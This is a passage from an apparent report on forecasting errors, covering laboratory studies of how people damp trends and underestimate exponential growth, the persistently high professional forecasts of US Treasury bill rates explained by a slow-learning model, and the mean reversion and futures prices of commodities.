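| 3.8 | 3.34 | 3.15 | 3.68 | 3.90 |
| 4.6 | | | 4.15 | 4.39 |
| 5.4 | | | 4.95 | 4.53 |
| 6.2 | | | 5.42 | 4.89 |

On the steepest line, forecasts rose 13% too slowly with low noise and 21% too slowly with high noise. On the shallowest, they rose up to twice as fast as the line. Under-adjustment cannot explain the result on the shallowest line, because a person who starts from the last point and moves too little would forecast a slope between 0 and the line's own slope of 0.6. If the explanation also allowed over-adjustment, it would fit any result unless it specified when each error occurs.

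Harvey and Reimers point out that moving a forecast towards the average trend is sensible for someone who is unsure how steep a series is. But the data in this experiment left little uncertainty about the slope. With 50 points and noise of 10 pixels, a regression would estimate the slope with a standard error of about 0.1, while the slopes in each set had a standard deviation of about 1.1. A statistician combining the series with the average trend would give the series about 99% of the weight. At this noise level, the participants' forecast slopes rose by only about 0.4 to 0.6 pixels for every pixel of actual slope. Either they judged slopes by eye much less precisely than a regression does, or they doubted that the slopes would last.

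### One series per person

Everyone in these two experiments saw 20 series, so a context effect could still explain the results. In the third experiment, each of 1,265 people saw a single series and received no feedback. The trend went up or down, and was slowing, straight or accelerating. The researchers again varied the noise, and labelled the graph as profits or losses. They analysed the forecasts of 965 of the participants.

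People damped the straight and accelerating trends even when they had seen no other series, so the mix of series in an experiment cannot fully explain the damping. The effect was large. Leaving aside stable differences between people, how far ahead they were forecasting accounts for 56% of the variation in their deviations from the accelerating trend and 29% for the straight one, as calculated from the published F-tests. People damped straight upward trends more than downward ones, the opposite of what earlier studies found.

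When the trend was slowing, people again forecast too steep a continuation, but here the horizon accounted for only about 1% of the variation. The result also depended on which extreme forecasts the researchers excluded. It was clearly significant under their main rule (p = .006), barely significant under a looser one (p = .048), and not significant when all 450 participants were included.

This weakness matters because anti-damping on a single series is the one result that a combination of under-adjustment and context effects cannot produce. Context could produce the anti-damping in the first two experiments, and under-adjustment could produce the damping in the third. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people have adapted to the growth rates typical of their environment. This explanation is simpler than a combination of two errors, but the evidence that best separates them is fragile, and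 repeating the experiment with the exclusion rule fixed in advance would be a better test. Theocharis and Harvey (2015), in *Order effects in judgmental forecasting*, still attributed damping to insufficient adjustment from the last data point.

A 1983 study by Keren, which Harvey and Reimers cite, provides some support for adaptation. Keren showed people in Canada and Israel a table of food prices that had risen exponentially for four years and asked them to forecast future prices. Both groups damped the trend, but the Israelis damped it much less. Keren attributed the difference to the Israelis' experience of higher inflation, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

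The profit and loss labels had a smaller effect, with forecasts about 2.5 pixels higher on average when the graph showed profits. Participants may have been optimistic, or they may have expected the company to act to reduce its losses. Forecasts for rising quantities may therefore depend partly on whether people welcome the rise.

### Underestimating exponential growth

Research on exponential growth, which Wagenaar and Sagaria began in 1975, has found much larger errors. When they asked people to continue a rapidly growing series, 90% gave an answer below half the correct value. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe the model that fitted these answers. If a series multiplies by e^b in each period, people continue it as if the growth factor were

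α × e^(βb)

A person with perfect perception would have α and β both equal to 1. For most people α was usually close to 1, but β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs.

Timmers and Wagenaar give the example of an index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 from 1971 to 1975. It multiplies by about 2.72 each year, so b is 1 and the correct forecast for 1980 is 22,026. With α at 1 and β at 0.20, a person would use a growth factor of only 1.22 and forecast about 400. With β at 0.04, the forecast would be about 180. Longer series do not help, as the title of *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* indicates. That paper attributes the error to people's estimate of the growth factor, which they then apply consistently.

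People forecast the same process more accurately when it runs downwards. If the index instead fell from 22,026 to 403 over the five years, the correct forecast for 1980 would be 3. Timmers and Wagenaar tested declining series on 35 students, some of whom forecast the value for 1980. The median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the most accurate quarter were about right. The numbers shown had already fallen most of the way to zero, and the answer had to lie between the last of them and zero. A rising quantity can sometimes be turned into a falling one, for example by giving the land area per person instead of the population.

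The coronavirus pandemic prompted further experiments. For one question in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, participants estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and the correct answer was about 1 million. When the researchers described the spread by its growth rate, 90% of participants gave too low a number, and the median answer was 15,000. When they gave the doubling time, 67% were too low and the median was 256,000. Participants were more accurate when asked how long it would take to reach 1 million cases, with a median answer of exactly 30 days under both descriptions. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, which tested 122 people, found that underestimates were largest on graphs with a linear scale, while some predictions on a logarithmic scale were close to the right value.

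Adaptation to growth that slows does not explain these errors well. The question about 1 million cases gave people the rate of spread, so they only had to work out what followed from it. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days in March 2020. Their average estimates rose in almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Because they were estimating past cases, an expectation that the epidemic would later slow cannot explain their errors.

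People can therefore forecast below an exponential trend either because they fail to compound the growth or because they can do the arithmetic but expect the growth to slow. The first group needs a doubling time or a logarithmic chart, while the second needs evidence about how long such growth usually lasts.

### Experience, feedback and training

Experience does not necessarily make people more sensitive to growth. Timmers and Wagenaar report that in the 1975 study, experience mainly raised α and left β low. Experienced people gave larger numbers in general but adjusted only slightly more for the growth rate. Their estimates would be closer to the true values on a fast-growing series but could be too high on a slow one.

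In more recent experiments with noisy graphs, people extended straight lines almost without bias but underestimated exponential curves. Knowing more mathematics seems to reduce this error, although it doesn't remove it.

In Harvey and Reimers' first experiment, participants damped steep trends even though they saw the outcomes after every trial. In the second, paying participants for accuracy made little difference. Theocharis and Harvey nevertheless list training with feedback, taking advice and combining several people's forecasts among the techniques that have improved judgmental forecasts in other studies. Most of these take time or money, so they tested a quicker and cheaper one, forecasting the most distant date first.

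In the first of two experiments, 120 students who had passed statistics courses saw 35 points and forecast the next five. People who forecast in the usual order appear to start each forecast from the previous one, so their random errors accumulate. Starting with the fifth point avoids this, because people then only have to fill in the points between it and the data. Across the two experiments, starting with the furthest point improved accuracy, especially at the longer horizons. The expected benefit comes from reducing noise, so it is unclear whether the technique would help someone whose main error is expecting a trend to flatten.

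### When damping improves forecasts

The experimenters counted damping as an error because they had designed their trends to continue. People who damp a trend from habit may be right more often outside the laboratory, and Lawrence and Makridakis wrote that damping "appears to reflect a good deal of common sense". The participants in the third experiment who forecast profits had even been told that the graph was based on real business trends.

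Statisticians have tested whether real trends justify damping. The standard method is damped-trend smoothing, which Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie developed in the 1980s after Gardner saw that US Navy forecasts of demand for spare parts were too high. The method keeps a running estimate of the current level, L, and of the trend per period, T, and updates both after each outcome:

L = w × outcome + (1 − w) × forecast

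T = v × (L − previous L) + (1 − v) × φ × previous T

forecast h periods ahead = L + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × T

The weights w and v, between 0 and 1, set how quickly the estimates respond to new data. The damping parameter φ sets how quickly the trend fades. The forecast is a straight sloping line when φ is 1 and flat when φ is 0.

Suppose L is 90, T is 10 and φ is 0.8. The forecasts for the next three years are 98, 104.4 and 109.5, compared with 100, 110 and 120 without damping. The forecasts rise by less each year and level off at 130. If the outcome after one year is 100 and both weights are 0.5, L becomes 99 and T becomes 8.5, so the next forecast is 99 + 0.8 × 8.5 = 105.8. If the series kept rising by 10 a year and the forecaster never changed φ or the weights, the one-year forecasts would eventually be about 6.7 too low.

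The forecaster chooses φ by fitting the model to past data. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, explains that a strong trend with little noise gives a value near 1, while a noisy or erratic trend gives a lower one. He interprets φ/(1 − φ) as the average number of periods before a trend changes, which is nine when φ is 0.9, four when it is 0.8 and one when it is 0.5. He thinks it foolish to project any trend when φ is as low as 0.5.

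This method produced the longer-range improvements mentioned earlier, on sets of 1,001 and later 3,003 real series from forecasting competitions. *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, the 1985 paper that introduced the method, compared it with a straight trend on the smaller set. When Gardner and McKenzie fitted it to the larger set, it damped the trend in 84% of the series, and in about half of those the remaining trend was negligible. Only about 12% of the series had forecasts with a strong undamped trend.

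The Theta method was more accurate than the damped trend in the later competition, but it is also conservative. Gardner cites a proof that it is equivalent to projecting half the slope of a straight line fitted to the data. He also tested methods on a real inventory system, where projecting the full trend consistently overestimated demand and led to far too much stock. Damping the trend cut the investment in stock by 7%, or $30 million, compared with the existing method, which projected no trend.

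These results support damping as a starting point when a forecaster knows little about why a series is rising. They also support damping noisier series more, as the participants did and the statistical method does. But they don't show that people damp by the right amount, and Gardner accepts that even the statistical method may forecast too low on strongly trending series. The fitted model would extend a long, regular rise with almost no damping, whereas Harvey and Reimers' participants damped steep lines even when the noise was low.

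### Charts without causes

Most participants were students, web volunteers or members of a reward scheme. They spent a few minutes on graphs of imaginary companies and knew nothing about the products, customers or reason for the growth. An expert on solar power knows about factories under construction, the cost of panels and changes in subsidies. That knowledge could correct a tendency to damp trends, but it could also give the expert more reasons to expect growth to slow, such as a shortage of land or grid connections.

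Professionals also have long experience of their subject, and research on interest rates includes statistical models of how they learn from it. If adaptation is the right explanation, this experience should influence the growth they consider normal. Harvey and Reimers suggest that sales forecasters who work through a list of products may carry expectations from one to the next, but they leave open whether this happens only between similar subjects. An engineer who had spent a career on power stations might expect solar capacity to grow at the rates typical of older technologies, but none of these experiments tested that.

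## US interest rates: decades of errors in one direction

Unlike the laboratory volunteers, professional forecasters of US interest rates know the subject, follow the news every day and see each outcome within months. They still erred mostly in one direction for almost four decades. The interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, the US government's short-term debt, fell from about 15% in 1981 to under 2% at the end of 2019, and forecasts of it were too high on average. This is the reverse of forecasting a rising series too low, so the errors, measured as outcome minus forecast, are negative.

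### The Treasury bill record

The forecasts come from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which started in 1968 and has been run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia since 1990. Its membership changes over time, and the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Predict Slightly Higher Growth in 2025 and 2026* drew on 33 people. The bank sends a questionnaire near the end of the first month of each quarter and collects answers until the middle of the second month. Each member forecasts the average bill rate for the current quarter and the next four.

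In a 2024 *Journal of Political Economy* study, Farmer and colleagues ran the four standard regression tests on the panel's average forecast from the third quarter of 1981 to the end of 2019. The table gives their working-paper estimates, with standard errors in brackets and mean errors in percentage points.

| Quarters ahead | Mean error | Slope on previous error | Slope of outcome on forecast | Slope of error on revision |
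|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.18 (0.05) | 0.30 (0.14) | 0.97 (0.02) | 0.23 (0.12) |
| 2 | −0.34 (0.09) | 0.27 (0.12) | 0.94 (0.02) | 0.34 (0.16) |
| 3 | −0.52 (0.14) | 0.24 (0.12) | 0.90 (0.04) | 0.62 (0.16) |
| 4 | −0.70 (0.19) | 0.13 (0.13) | 0.86 (0.05) | |

All four mean errors are more than three and a half standard errors from zero, even though the standard errors allow for overlapping forecasts. The positive slopes on revisions mean that when the panel cut its forecast, it usually cut it too little. Errors also tended to persist from one period to the next, although that evidence is weaker and disappears at four quarters.

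Disagreement within the panel cannot explain the bias. When Farmer and colleagues pooled the individual forecasts, the mean error a year ahead was −0.68, close to the median forecaster's −0.62.

The panel also did worse on this measure than a constant forecast of no change would have. Between 1981 and 2019 the rate fell by an average of about 0.09 points a quarter, so a no-change forecast would have been too high by roughly a third of a point after a year. The panel's forecasts were too high by 0.70 points, so its members typically expected the rate to rise. They were forecasting mean reversion, a stronger claim than the trend damping seen in most of the laboratory experiments.

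The average conceals errors in both directions. In 1985–1987, 1991–1993 and 2001–2003 the rate fell while the panel kept expecting it to recover. When it rose in 1988–1989, 1994 and 1999–2000, the panel expected it to rise more slowly than it did. Forecasters who thought it less harmful to forecast too high than too low would have been too high in all of these periods. According to Farmer and colleagues, the panel seems to have expected a slow return to a "normal" rate, which was close to the average over the previous business cycle and fell over the years.

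The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) growth forecasts show a different pattern. Their mean errors ranged from 0.27 points one year ahead to −0.62 four years ahead, and none was clearly different from zero. The slope on revisions was −1.63 at four years and −1.46 at five, which indicates over-reaction. The forecasts were repeatedly too low during the late-1990s boom and too high after the 2008 financial crisis, when the CBO expected a rapid recovery. A general tendency of experts to react too slowly would not explain both the interest rate errors and the growth errors.

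### A long-run level that moves

Farmer and colleagues explain the interest rate errors with a model in which the bill rate, y, is the sum of a long-run level, m, and a temporary gap, x:

y = m + x

The long-run level follows a random walk without drift, so any change in it is permanent. The gap shrinks towards zero, with a fraction ρ of it surviving each quarter, while new shocks keep disturbing it. A forecaster who knows m, x and ρ should therefore say:

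forecast h quarters ahead = m + ρ^h × x

Suppose the rate is 5%, and the forecaster believes that its long-run level is 7% and that 90% of any gap between the two remains after each quarter. The rate is 2 points below that level, so the forecast for next quarter is 7 − 0.9 × 2 = 5.2%. The forecasts for the following three quarters are 5.38%, 5.54% and 5.69%. If the long-run level has in fact fallen to 5% and the rate stays there, the year-ahead forecast will be 0.69 points too high, almost exactly the panel's average error.

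The forecaster cannot observe the long-run level and has to infer it from the rate by judging what share of each surprise, γ, is permanent. If γ is 9% and the rate comes in one point below the forecast, a forecaster who was previously sure of both components should lower the estimate of the long-run level by 0.09 points and that of the gap by 0.91. If ρ is 0.76, a third of the change in the gap will remain after four more quarters, so the forecast for that quarter should fall by 0.09 + 0.30 = 0.39 points.

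Now suppose the true values are γ = 30% and ρ = 0.95. The right revision is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.81 = 0.87 points. The forecaster revised by less than half that much, although every step of the calculation was correct given their beliefs.

### Beliefs formed in 1951

The lower pair of values, 9% and 0.76, are the averages of the beliefs that Farmer and colleagues attribute to forecasters in 1951. They start in that year because an agreement with the Treasury that March freed the Federal Reserve to set interest rates independently. Since 1942 the Fed had held the short-term rate low to help finance the war and the debt it left, and before that the United States had mostly been on a gold or silver standard.

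Rates had been stable over the long run under those standards. The yield on British consols, government bonds with no repayment date, never rose above 6% between 1727 and 1951, even during the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War. A forecaster who knew this history would have had good reason to expect large movements in interest rates to fade. Rates then rose for three decades, to levels no major capital market had seen, before falling for almost four decades.

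In the model, a simulated forecaster starts in 1951 with a range of possible values for each parameter, updates these ranges with the actual bill rate using Bayes' rule, and makes forecasts from 1961 onwards. The starting ranges have standard deviations of 0.07 for ρ and 0.08 for γ. By 2019 the estimate of ρ has risen to about 0.9, but the estimate of γ stays between 0.1 and 0.2 for most of the period.

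Between 1981 and 2019, this forecaster's predictions were too high by an average of 0.15 percentage points one quarter ahead and 0.51 points four quarters ahead, nearly three-quarters of the panel's error. The errors are autocorrelated, and the slope of the errors on forecast revisions rises with the horizon from 0.39 to 0.89, somewhat higher than the panel's.

Learning is slow because quarterly data contain little information about the long run. Most quarterly movement is temporary, and seven decades of data include only one large rise and one large fall. When a rate stays low for years, the forecaster also has to decide whether the gap between the rate and its long-run level is closing slowly or the long-run level has changed. Raising either ρ or γ would make the model fit such a period better, so the forecaster can't tell from the fit which of them was wrong.

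To check whether the errors came from using the wrong model, Farmer and colleagues simulated 500 histories of 275 quarters each in which the model was true, with ρ at 0.95 and γ at 0.3. Forecasters who started with estimates well below these values made autocorrelated errors and under-reacted to news, and their estimates were still far too low after almost 70 years. Forecasters whose beliefs were centred on the true values did neither. In separate simulations with low persistence, forecasters who initially overestimated it over-reacted.

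The simulations also suggest that the panel's slope of outcomes on forecasts, 0.86 in the first table, is not evidence of bias. Even when simulated beliefs were centred on the truth, the slope averaged 0.83 at four quarters, because the test is unreliable on short records of a persistent series.

In the model, changes in the long-run level are as likely to be up as down, so the mean forecast error across many histories would be zero. In hindsight, the simulated forecaster's estimate of the long-run level was too low until the early 1980s, and too high from then until near the end of the period. The Treasury bill record starts in 1981, close to the peak, so it contains the long fall but not the long rise. If the survey had begun in 1961, the average error might have been much smaller, even with forecasters just as slow to learn.

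### Beliefs chosen with hindsight

Nobody recorded what forecasters believed in 1951, so Farmer and colleagues searched for the starting beliefs that best reproduced the 15 estimates in the first table and a set of results on bond yields. They then argued that these beliefs were reasonable. The search varied only four numbers, so it could not have matched just any pattern. But the 15 estimates are closely related, so matching them is weaker evidence than 15 separate successes would be.

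Farmer and colleagues found somewhat different starting beliefs when they matched the panel's forecasts and long-term bond yields directly. The best starting values of ρ were lower, and the mean error a year ahead was −0.72. The data therefore do not identify a single set of 1951 beliefs, although in both versions forecasters initially expected most movements in the rate to fade.

Farmer and colleagues tried starting the forecasters with very loose beliefs, so that almost any value of γ was about equally likely. This halved the panel's mean error, to −0.35 points a year ahead, because the forecasts came close to predicting no change. But in a separate comparison of accuracy, loose beliefs made the typical error slightly smaller at short horizons and slightly larger at longer ones, with no net gain. If bias falls while total error stays the same, the errors must vary more around their average.

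The bias would have remained even if forecasters had known in 1951 what could be learned from the data by 2019. A simulated forecaster who started with approximately the model's final beliefs still forecast rates 0.43 points too high a year ahead. This suggests that much of the average error came from a fall in rates that few reasonable people would have predicted, and a smaller part from beliefs that underestimated how long movements last.

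With either the original or the loose beliefs, the model's errors were about 3% smaller than the panel's. This is weak evidence against the panel, because the model had the full quarter's interest rate, while the panel answered in the middle of the quarter. The researchers had also chosen the original beliefs with hindsight.

The panel also used information other than past rates, which are the model's only input. From 2012 to 2015 the Fed said it would keep its rate near zero for several years, and the panel's forecasts reflected this, while the model kept predicting a rise. In another version of the model, Farmer and colleagues let forecasters reset their beliefs in 1990, on the theory that the Fed had by then convinced them it would keep inflation low. The best-fitting average for γ fell from 0.19 to 0.11, and the model's year-ahead error grew to −0.60, closer to the panel's. If that theory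 is right, forecasters became more confident in a stable long-run level just as that level was falling.

Bond prices offer a partial check, since traders have money at stake. Under the expectations hypothesis, the yield on a long-term bond equals the average short-term rate that traders expect over its life, plus a constant premium for risk. In the earlier example, with the rate at 5% and expected to return to 7%, a ten-year bond would yield about 6.5% plus the premium. Its yield should then rise as the low rates of the first few quarters drop out of the average.

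In practice, long-term yields have tended to fall when they were well above short-term rates. In the standard regression, the expectations hypothesis implies a slope of 1, but the estimate for ten-year bonds is −2.75. The learning model gives −2.55, because its forecasters keep lowering their estimate of the long-run level. However, the model's starting beliefs were chosen partly to fit these results, so the match is weaker evidence for the model than it appears. Many economists attribute the pattern to changes in the risk premium, in which case bond traders may not have misjudged future rates at all.

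### Information frictions and over-reaction

Coibion and Gorodnichenko attribute under-reaction to information frictions, such as late or noisy data, rather than to learning. Farmer and colleagues find this plausible for households and firms but not for professionals, who can look up the exact Treasury bill rate at any time. A defender of the information-friction view could reply that professionals need news about where rates are going, such as the Fed's intentions, which nobody observes precisely.

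Individual forecasts provide a better test. Information frictions can make the consensus under-react, but a rational individual's revisions should still not predict that individual's errors. In the pooled Treasury bill forecasts, the slopes of individual errors on revisions were 0.05, 0.18 and 0.29 for one, two and three quarters ahead, and the last two were clearly above zero. The consensus slopes were 0.23, 0.34 and 0.62. Information frictions could explain why the consensus slopes were larger, but not why individuals under-reacted.

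Frictions also explain little of the average error. The panel revised its forecasts by an average of −0.18 points between the four-quarter and three-quarter horizons, which is the difference between the mean errors at those horizons. Multiplying this revision by the slope of 0.62 gives −0.11, compared with a mean error of −0.52 at three quarters. Slow reaction to news therefore explains about a fifth of the error. The other −0.41 is in the intercept, which should be zero if frictions are the only problem. The same calculation for the learning model also leaves most of its error, −0.30 out of −0.40, in the intercept.

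The economist Pedro Bordalo and co-authors reported in 2020 that individual forecasters over-react to news about several economic variables, even though the consensus under-reacts. In their model, forecasters receive noisy information and give too much weight to outcomes that the latest news has made more likely. But Bordalo and co-authors did not find over-reaction for interest rates, so it cannot be the source of the Treasury bill errors. Farmer and colleagues see learning as an alternative to the model's noisy information, and say that over-reaction could be combined with learning for other variables.

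The slopes may also hide changes over time. *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter, describes new work by Stillwagon in which the regression's conclusions reverse once it allows for sudden shifts in the relationship between revisions and errors in the US survey. If this holds for interest rates, there may be no constant degree of under-reaction for a theory to explain.

### Could forecasters have corrected the bias at the time?

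A forecaster in 1990 could not have known that the average error up to 2019 would be 0.70 points. According to Farmer and colleagues, the forecasters in their model cannot use past errors to do better, because they have already drawn the correct conclusions from them. They expect their future errors to average zero, and each further fall in the rate surprises them.

Eva and Winkler's real-time corrections, described earlier, provide a test on actual forecasts. For interest rates they used forecasts from Blue Chip, another survey of professionals, starting in 1988, and they began making corrections ten years later. The table shows the change in mean squared error for forecasts three quarters ahead. A negative number means the correction helped.

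| Forecast | Correcting for the average error | Correcting for under-reaction to news |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month Treasury yield | −13% | −18% |
| Federal funds rate | −6% | −20% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | −30% | 0% |
| Real GDP growth | +4% | +12% |
| Unemployment rate | +3% | +25% |

The corrections made the forecasts of growth and unemployment worse, but they mostly improved the forecasts of interest rates, and those gains are large for economic forecasting. Eva and Winkler suspect that the average error explains the results in both columns. Their correction for under-reaction has no intercept, so when revisions and errors are both usually negative, it also removes some of the average error.

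In the earlier example, subtracting an average error of 0.70 percentage points from the 5.69% forecast gives 4.99%, which is almost the current rate. The correction thus removes much of the expected return to normal, leaving nearly a forecast of no change.

This is the strongest evidence against the claim that the forecasters did as well as they could. Farmer and colleagues support that claim partly with research by Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma, who found that adding past revisions to a forecasting model made its predictions worse. But Eva and Winkler say that finding concerns growth and inflation, and they found the opposite for short-term interest rates.

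The success of the correction does not prove that forecasters were irrational. It worked because rates kept falling after the late 1990s, and a person at the time could reasonably have thought that the fall was nearly over. Because the various interest rates fell together, success on several of them is little more evidence than success on one. Eva and Winkler say that the errors may reflect firm prior beliefs about the long run, as in the learning model. Forecasters with less firm beliefs would have made some of this correction themselves and forecast more accurately over these two decades.

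### When rates rose

After 2021, forecasters faced their first large test with rising rates since the survey began asking about Treasury bills. According to the Peterson Foundation, which studies the federal budget, the Fed raised its main rate from near zero to between 5.25% and 5.5% by July 2023 and started to cut it in September 2024. Inflation forecasters were slow to respond to the surge in prices that led the Fed to raise rates. Eva and Winkler found that correcting consumer price forecasts for under-reaction would have made them less accurate from 2007 to 2020 but more accurate in 2021 and 2022.

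Long-range forecasts of interest rates were too low. In early 2021 the CBO expected ten-year Treasury notes to yield 2.5% in 2026, but by February 2026 its projection for the year was 4.1%, according to the House Budget Committee (2026). Yields averaged 4.0% in 2023 and 4.2% in 2024, after staying below 3% for most of the 2010s, according to *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028* by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a think tank. The 2021 projection seems to repeat the old error in the opposite direction, since a forecaster who expects rates to stay near recent levels will be too high when rates fall and too low when they rise.

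This is evidence against a fixed tendency to forecast high rates, but it fits both learning and information frictions, because both predict that forecasters will be slow to catch up whether rates rise or fall. It also shows the danger of correcting for the average error. Forecasts were already too low, and a forecaster who kept subtracting half a point or more, based on the previous three decades, would have made them even lower.

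The recent rise in rates also complicates later evaluations. CBO (2025) compares the agency's forecasts, some from as early as 1976, with those of the Administration, the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip. Over such a long record, forecasts that were too low during the recent rise offset some of those that were too high during the long fall. The mean error could move towards zero without any improvement in forecasting, so the evaluation needs separate averages for periods of rising and falling rates.

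Once rates were high, forecasters again expected them to fall back, and at first they fell more slowly than expected. In the Philadelphia Fed's twice-yearly survey, economists predicted in December 2024 that the Treasury bill rate would be 3.90% at the end of June 2025. In June 2025 they raised that forecast to 4.30% but still predicted a fall to 3.40% by the end of 2026. In December 2025 they lowered the end-of-2026 forecast to 3.00% and predicted no further change in 2027. The White House (2026) budget assumptions, which use information up to November 2025, have the rate falling from 5.0% in 2024 to 3.1% and staying there for the rest of the projection.

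These forecasts depend on a long-run level of about 3%, which nobody can observe. In May 2026 the Survey of Professional Forecasters put inflation for the second quarter at an annual rate of 6%, more than double its estimate three months earlier. InvestmentNews' *Inflation forecast surges to 6% for Q2* (2026) reported that this had increased the odds of a rate rise. If the Fed raises rates, the forecast of 3.00% for the end of 2026 is likely to be too low.

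## Commodity prices: when predicting a return to the average is right

Forecasts that commodity prices will fall after a long rise have a more concrete basis than forecasts that interest rates would return to normal, which relied on a long-run level that nobody could observe. When copper or coffee is expensive, producers expand and buyers economise, and both responses push the price back down. The timing is hard to predict, because a new mine can take many years to open and the price may keep rising in the meantime.

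### Why high prices tend to fall

Suppose demand for a metal rises permanently by 6%. In the first year producers can do little to respond, so each 1% increase in the price adds only 0.1% to supply and cuts demand by 0.2%. The price has to rise by 20% to balance the market, since 20 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 6. Several years later, new mines have opened and manufacturers have switched to other materials. Each 1% increase in the price now adds 0.5% to supply and cuts demand by 0.7%, so an increase of 5% is enough. The price has lost three-quarters of its gain even though the rise in demand is permanent.

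In this example, a forecast of a full return to the old price would be too low, because the price settles 5% above it. The forecast would be much worse if demand kept growing by 6% a year, because demand would rise again before the market had adjusted to the previous increase.

The World Bank (2024) used this kind of reasoning when its beverage price index reached its highest level in almost five decades. It expected the index to rise by more than 20% in 2024, then fall by 12% in 2025 as more coffee and cocoa reached the market. It also warned that prices could exceed the forecast if the weather did not improve as expected.

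There is good statistical evidence for reversion over several years. *Forecasting Commodity Prices: Looking for a Benchmark* examines the real, or inflation-adjusted, prices of two grades of crude oil, natural gas, copper, gold, silver, wheat and maize. For every month from December 1999 to February 2021, it forecasts each price up to five years ahead, using only data available at the time. Each horizon has its own regression:

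change in price over h months = a + b × current price + u

A negative b means that high prices tend to fall. If b is −0.4 at five years, for example, the forecast closes 40% of the gap between the current price and its long-run average. These forecasts were on average more accurate than forecasts of no change, with the largest gains for silver, copper and wheat, but the no-change forecasts were more accurate for oil and gold. A simpler model with one constant speed of reversion was more accurate than the no-change forecast for every commodity except gold.

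Gold is a plausible exception. People keep most of it instead of using it up, so a year's mining adds little to the amount owners could sell, and a high price does not bring a large amount of new supply.

Many published forecasts are not adjusted for inflation, which complicates the comparison. If other prices rise by 3% a year, a commodity whose real price falls by 10% over five years still costs about 4% more in dollars. An analyst can therefore expect the real price to fall back toward its average and still publish a rising forecast.

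### What a futures price can tell a forecaster

A futures contract fixes a price today for delivery on a later date. If oil for delivery next December trades at $80, buyers and sellers with money at stake have agreed on that price, so it can be read as the market's forecast. The forecast is imperfect, partly because storage limits how far the futures price can rise above the current price.

Suppose oil costs $80 today and storing and financing a barrel for a year costs $4. If the one-year futures price were $90, a trader could buy oil now, agree to sell it in a year, and lock in a profit of $6 a barrel. Traders would keep doing this until the gap between the two prices shrank to about $4. The reverse trade is to sell oil now and agree to buy it back in a year. This requires stocks to sell, and in a shortage the owners of oil want to keep it, because a refinery that runs out has to stop. Economists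 call the benefit of having the commodity on hand the convenience yield. Futures prices can therefore fall far below the current price when supplies are tight, but they cannot rise far above it.

This limit means that a flat price forecast for a storable commodity can be reasonable even when everyone expects demand to grow. If traders become convinced that oil will be much more expensive in five years, they will buy and store some now, which raises today's price and leaves a smaller rise to come. *Evaluating the forecasting performance of commodity futures prices* addresses the complaint that futures prices often follow a relatively flat path while global demand steadily increases. This defence of flat forecasts does not apply to solar capacity, because nobody can buy next decade's installations today and store them.

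A futures price also contains a risk premium, the compensation one side of the contract receives for taking on the other's risk. *Commodity Price Forecasts, Futures Prices and Pricing Models* (Cortazar, Millard and colleagues, 2016) shows how hard this premium is to measure. In February 2014, oil for delivery four and a half years later traded at $77.90, while the median analyst forecast for 2018 was $96.50, about 24% higher. If traders expected the same price as the analysts, buyers of the futures contract stood to earn nearly 5% a year. But a standard pricing model fitted to a year of futures prices alone implied an expected price of $365.80, because those prices contain little information about the oil price's average growth. The researchers added analysts' forecasts to the model to bring its expected price down to a believable level.

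Another weakness of distant contracts is that few people trade them. In the oil data used in *Oil price analysts' forecasts* (Figuerola-Ferretti, Rodríguez and Schwartz, 2021), contracts for delivery a little over two years ahead traded on only about 40% of market days.

Even so, futures have a respectable record. In the study of benchmarks, they were more accurate on average than a no-change forecast at horizons of up to a year. The gains were largest for gold and natural gas, but the no-change forecast was hard to beat for copper, wheat and maize. *The Predictive Content of Commodity Futures* (Chinn and Coibion, 2013) also found large differences between commodities. *Do Commodity Futures Help Forecast Spot Prices?* (Reichsfeld and Roache, 2011) studied ten commodities at horizons of up to two years and concluded that the futures forecast was hard to beat. Futures performed about equally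 well in rising and falling markets.

### Experts against futures and no change

The World Bank has published commodity forecasts since the 1970s, and governments and development banks use them to plan investments. Warr (1990), in *Predictive performance of the World Bank's commodity price projections*, compared the Bank's forecasts for 18 commodities with actual prices up to 1985. All prices were adjusted for inflation, and the forecasts were made one to six years ahead.

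Warr first regressed outcomes on forecasts, allowing for a time trend. For forecasts one year ahead, the estimated slope was below 1 for every commodity, and for 12 of the 18 he rejected the hypothesis that the forecasts were sound. For forecasts two years ahead, he rejected it for 14. He concluded that the Bank tended to predict the direction of price changes correctly but exaggerate their size.

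The evidence for exaggeration is stronger than the evidence on direction. Eight of the one-year slopes and 13 of the two-year slopes were negative, so after allowing for the trend, higher forecasts for those commodities went with lower prices. As in any such regression, judgment noise would also have lowered the slopes.

Warr then compared the Bank's forecasts with a forecast of no change. One year ahead, the no-change forecast had the smaller mean squared error for 15 of the 18 commodities, although the difference was statistically significant only for tin. The Bank was not significantly better for any commodity at one or two years. For longer horizons, Warr pooled the commodities. The table shows the squared error of the no-change forecast divided by that of the Bank, so a figure above 1 means the Bank was more accurate.

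| Years ahead | Most forecasts for any commodity | All commodities | Without petroleum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1.32 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.70 | 2.33 |

Warr takes the six-year result as a sign that models of supply and demand become more useful at long horizons. That would fit the later evidence on mean reversion, but the result comes from only two forecasts for each of 16 commodities. The 32 errors are also far from independent, because commodity prices tend to move together. In a preliminary draft, *Using Co-Movements to Forecast Commodity Prices*, West and Wong (2012) found that ten real prices drifted slowly towards a common factor. It is also hard to see why the Bank should have done worse than a no-change forecast at five years and much better than one at six.

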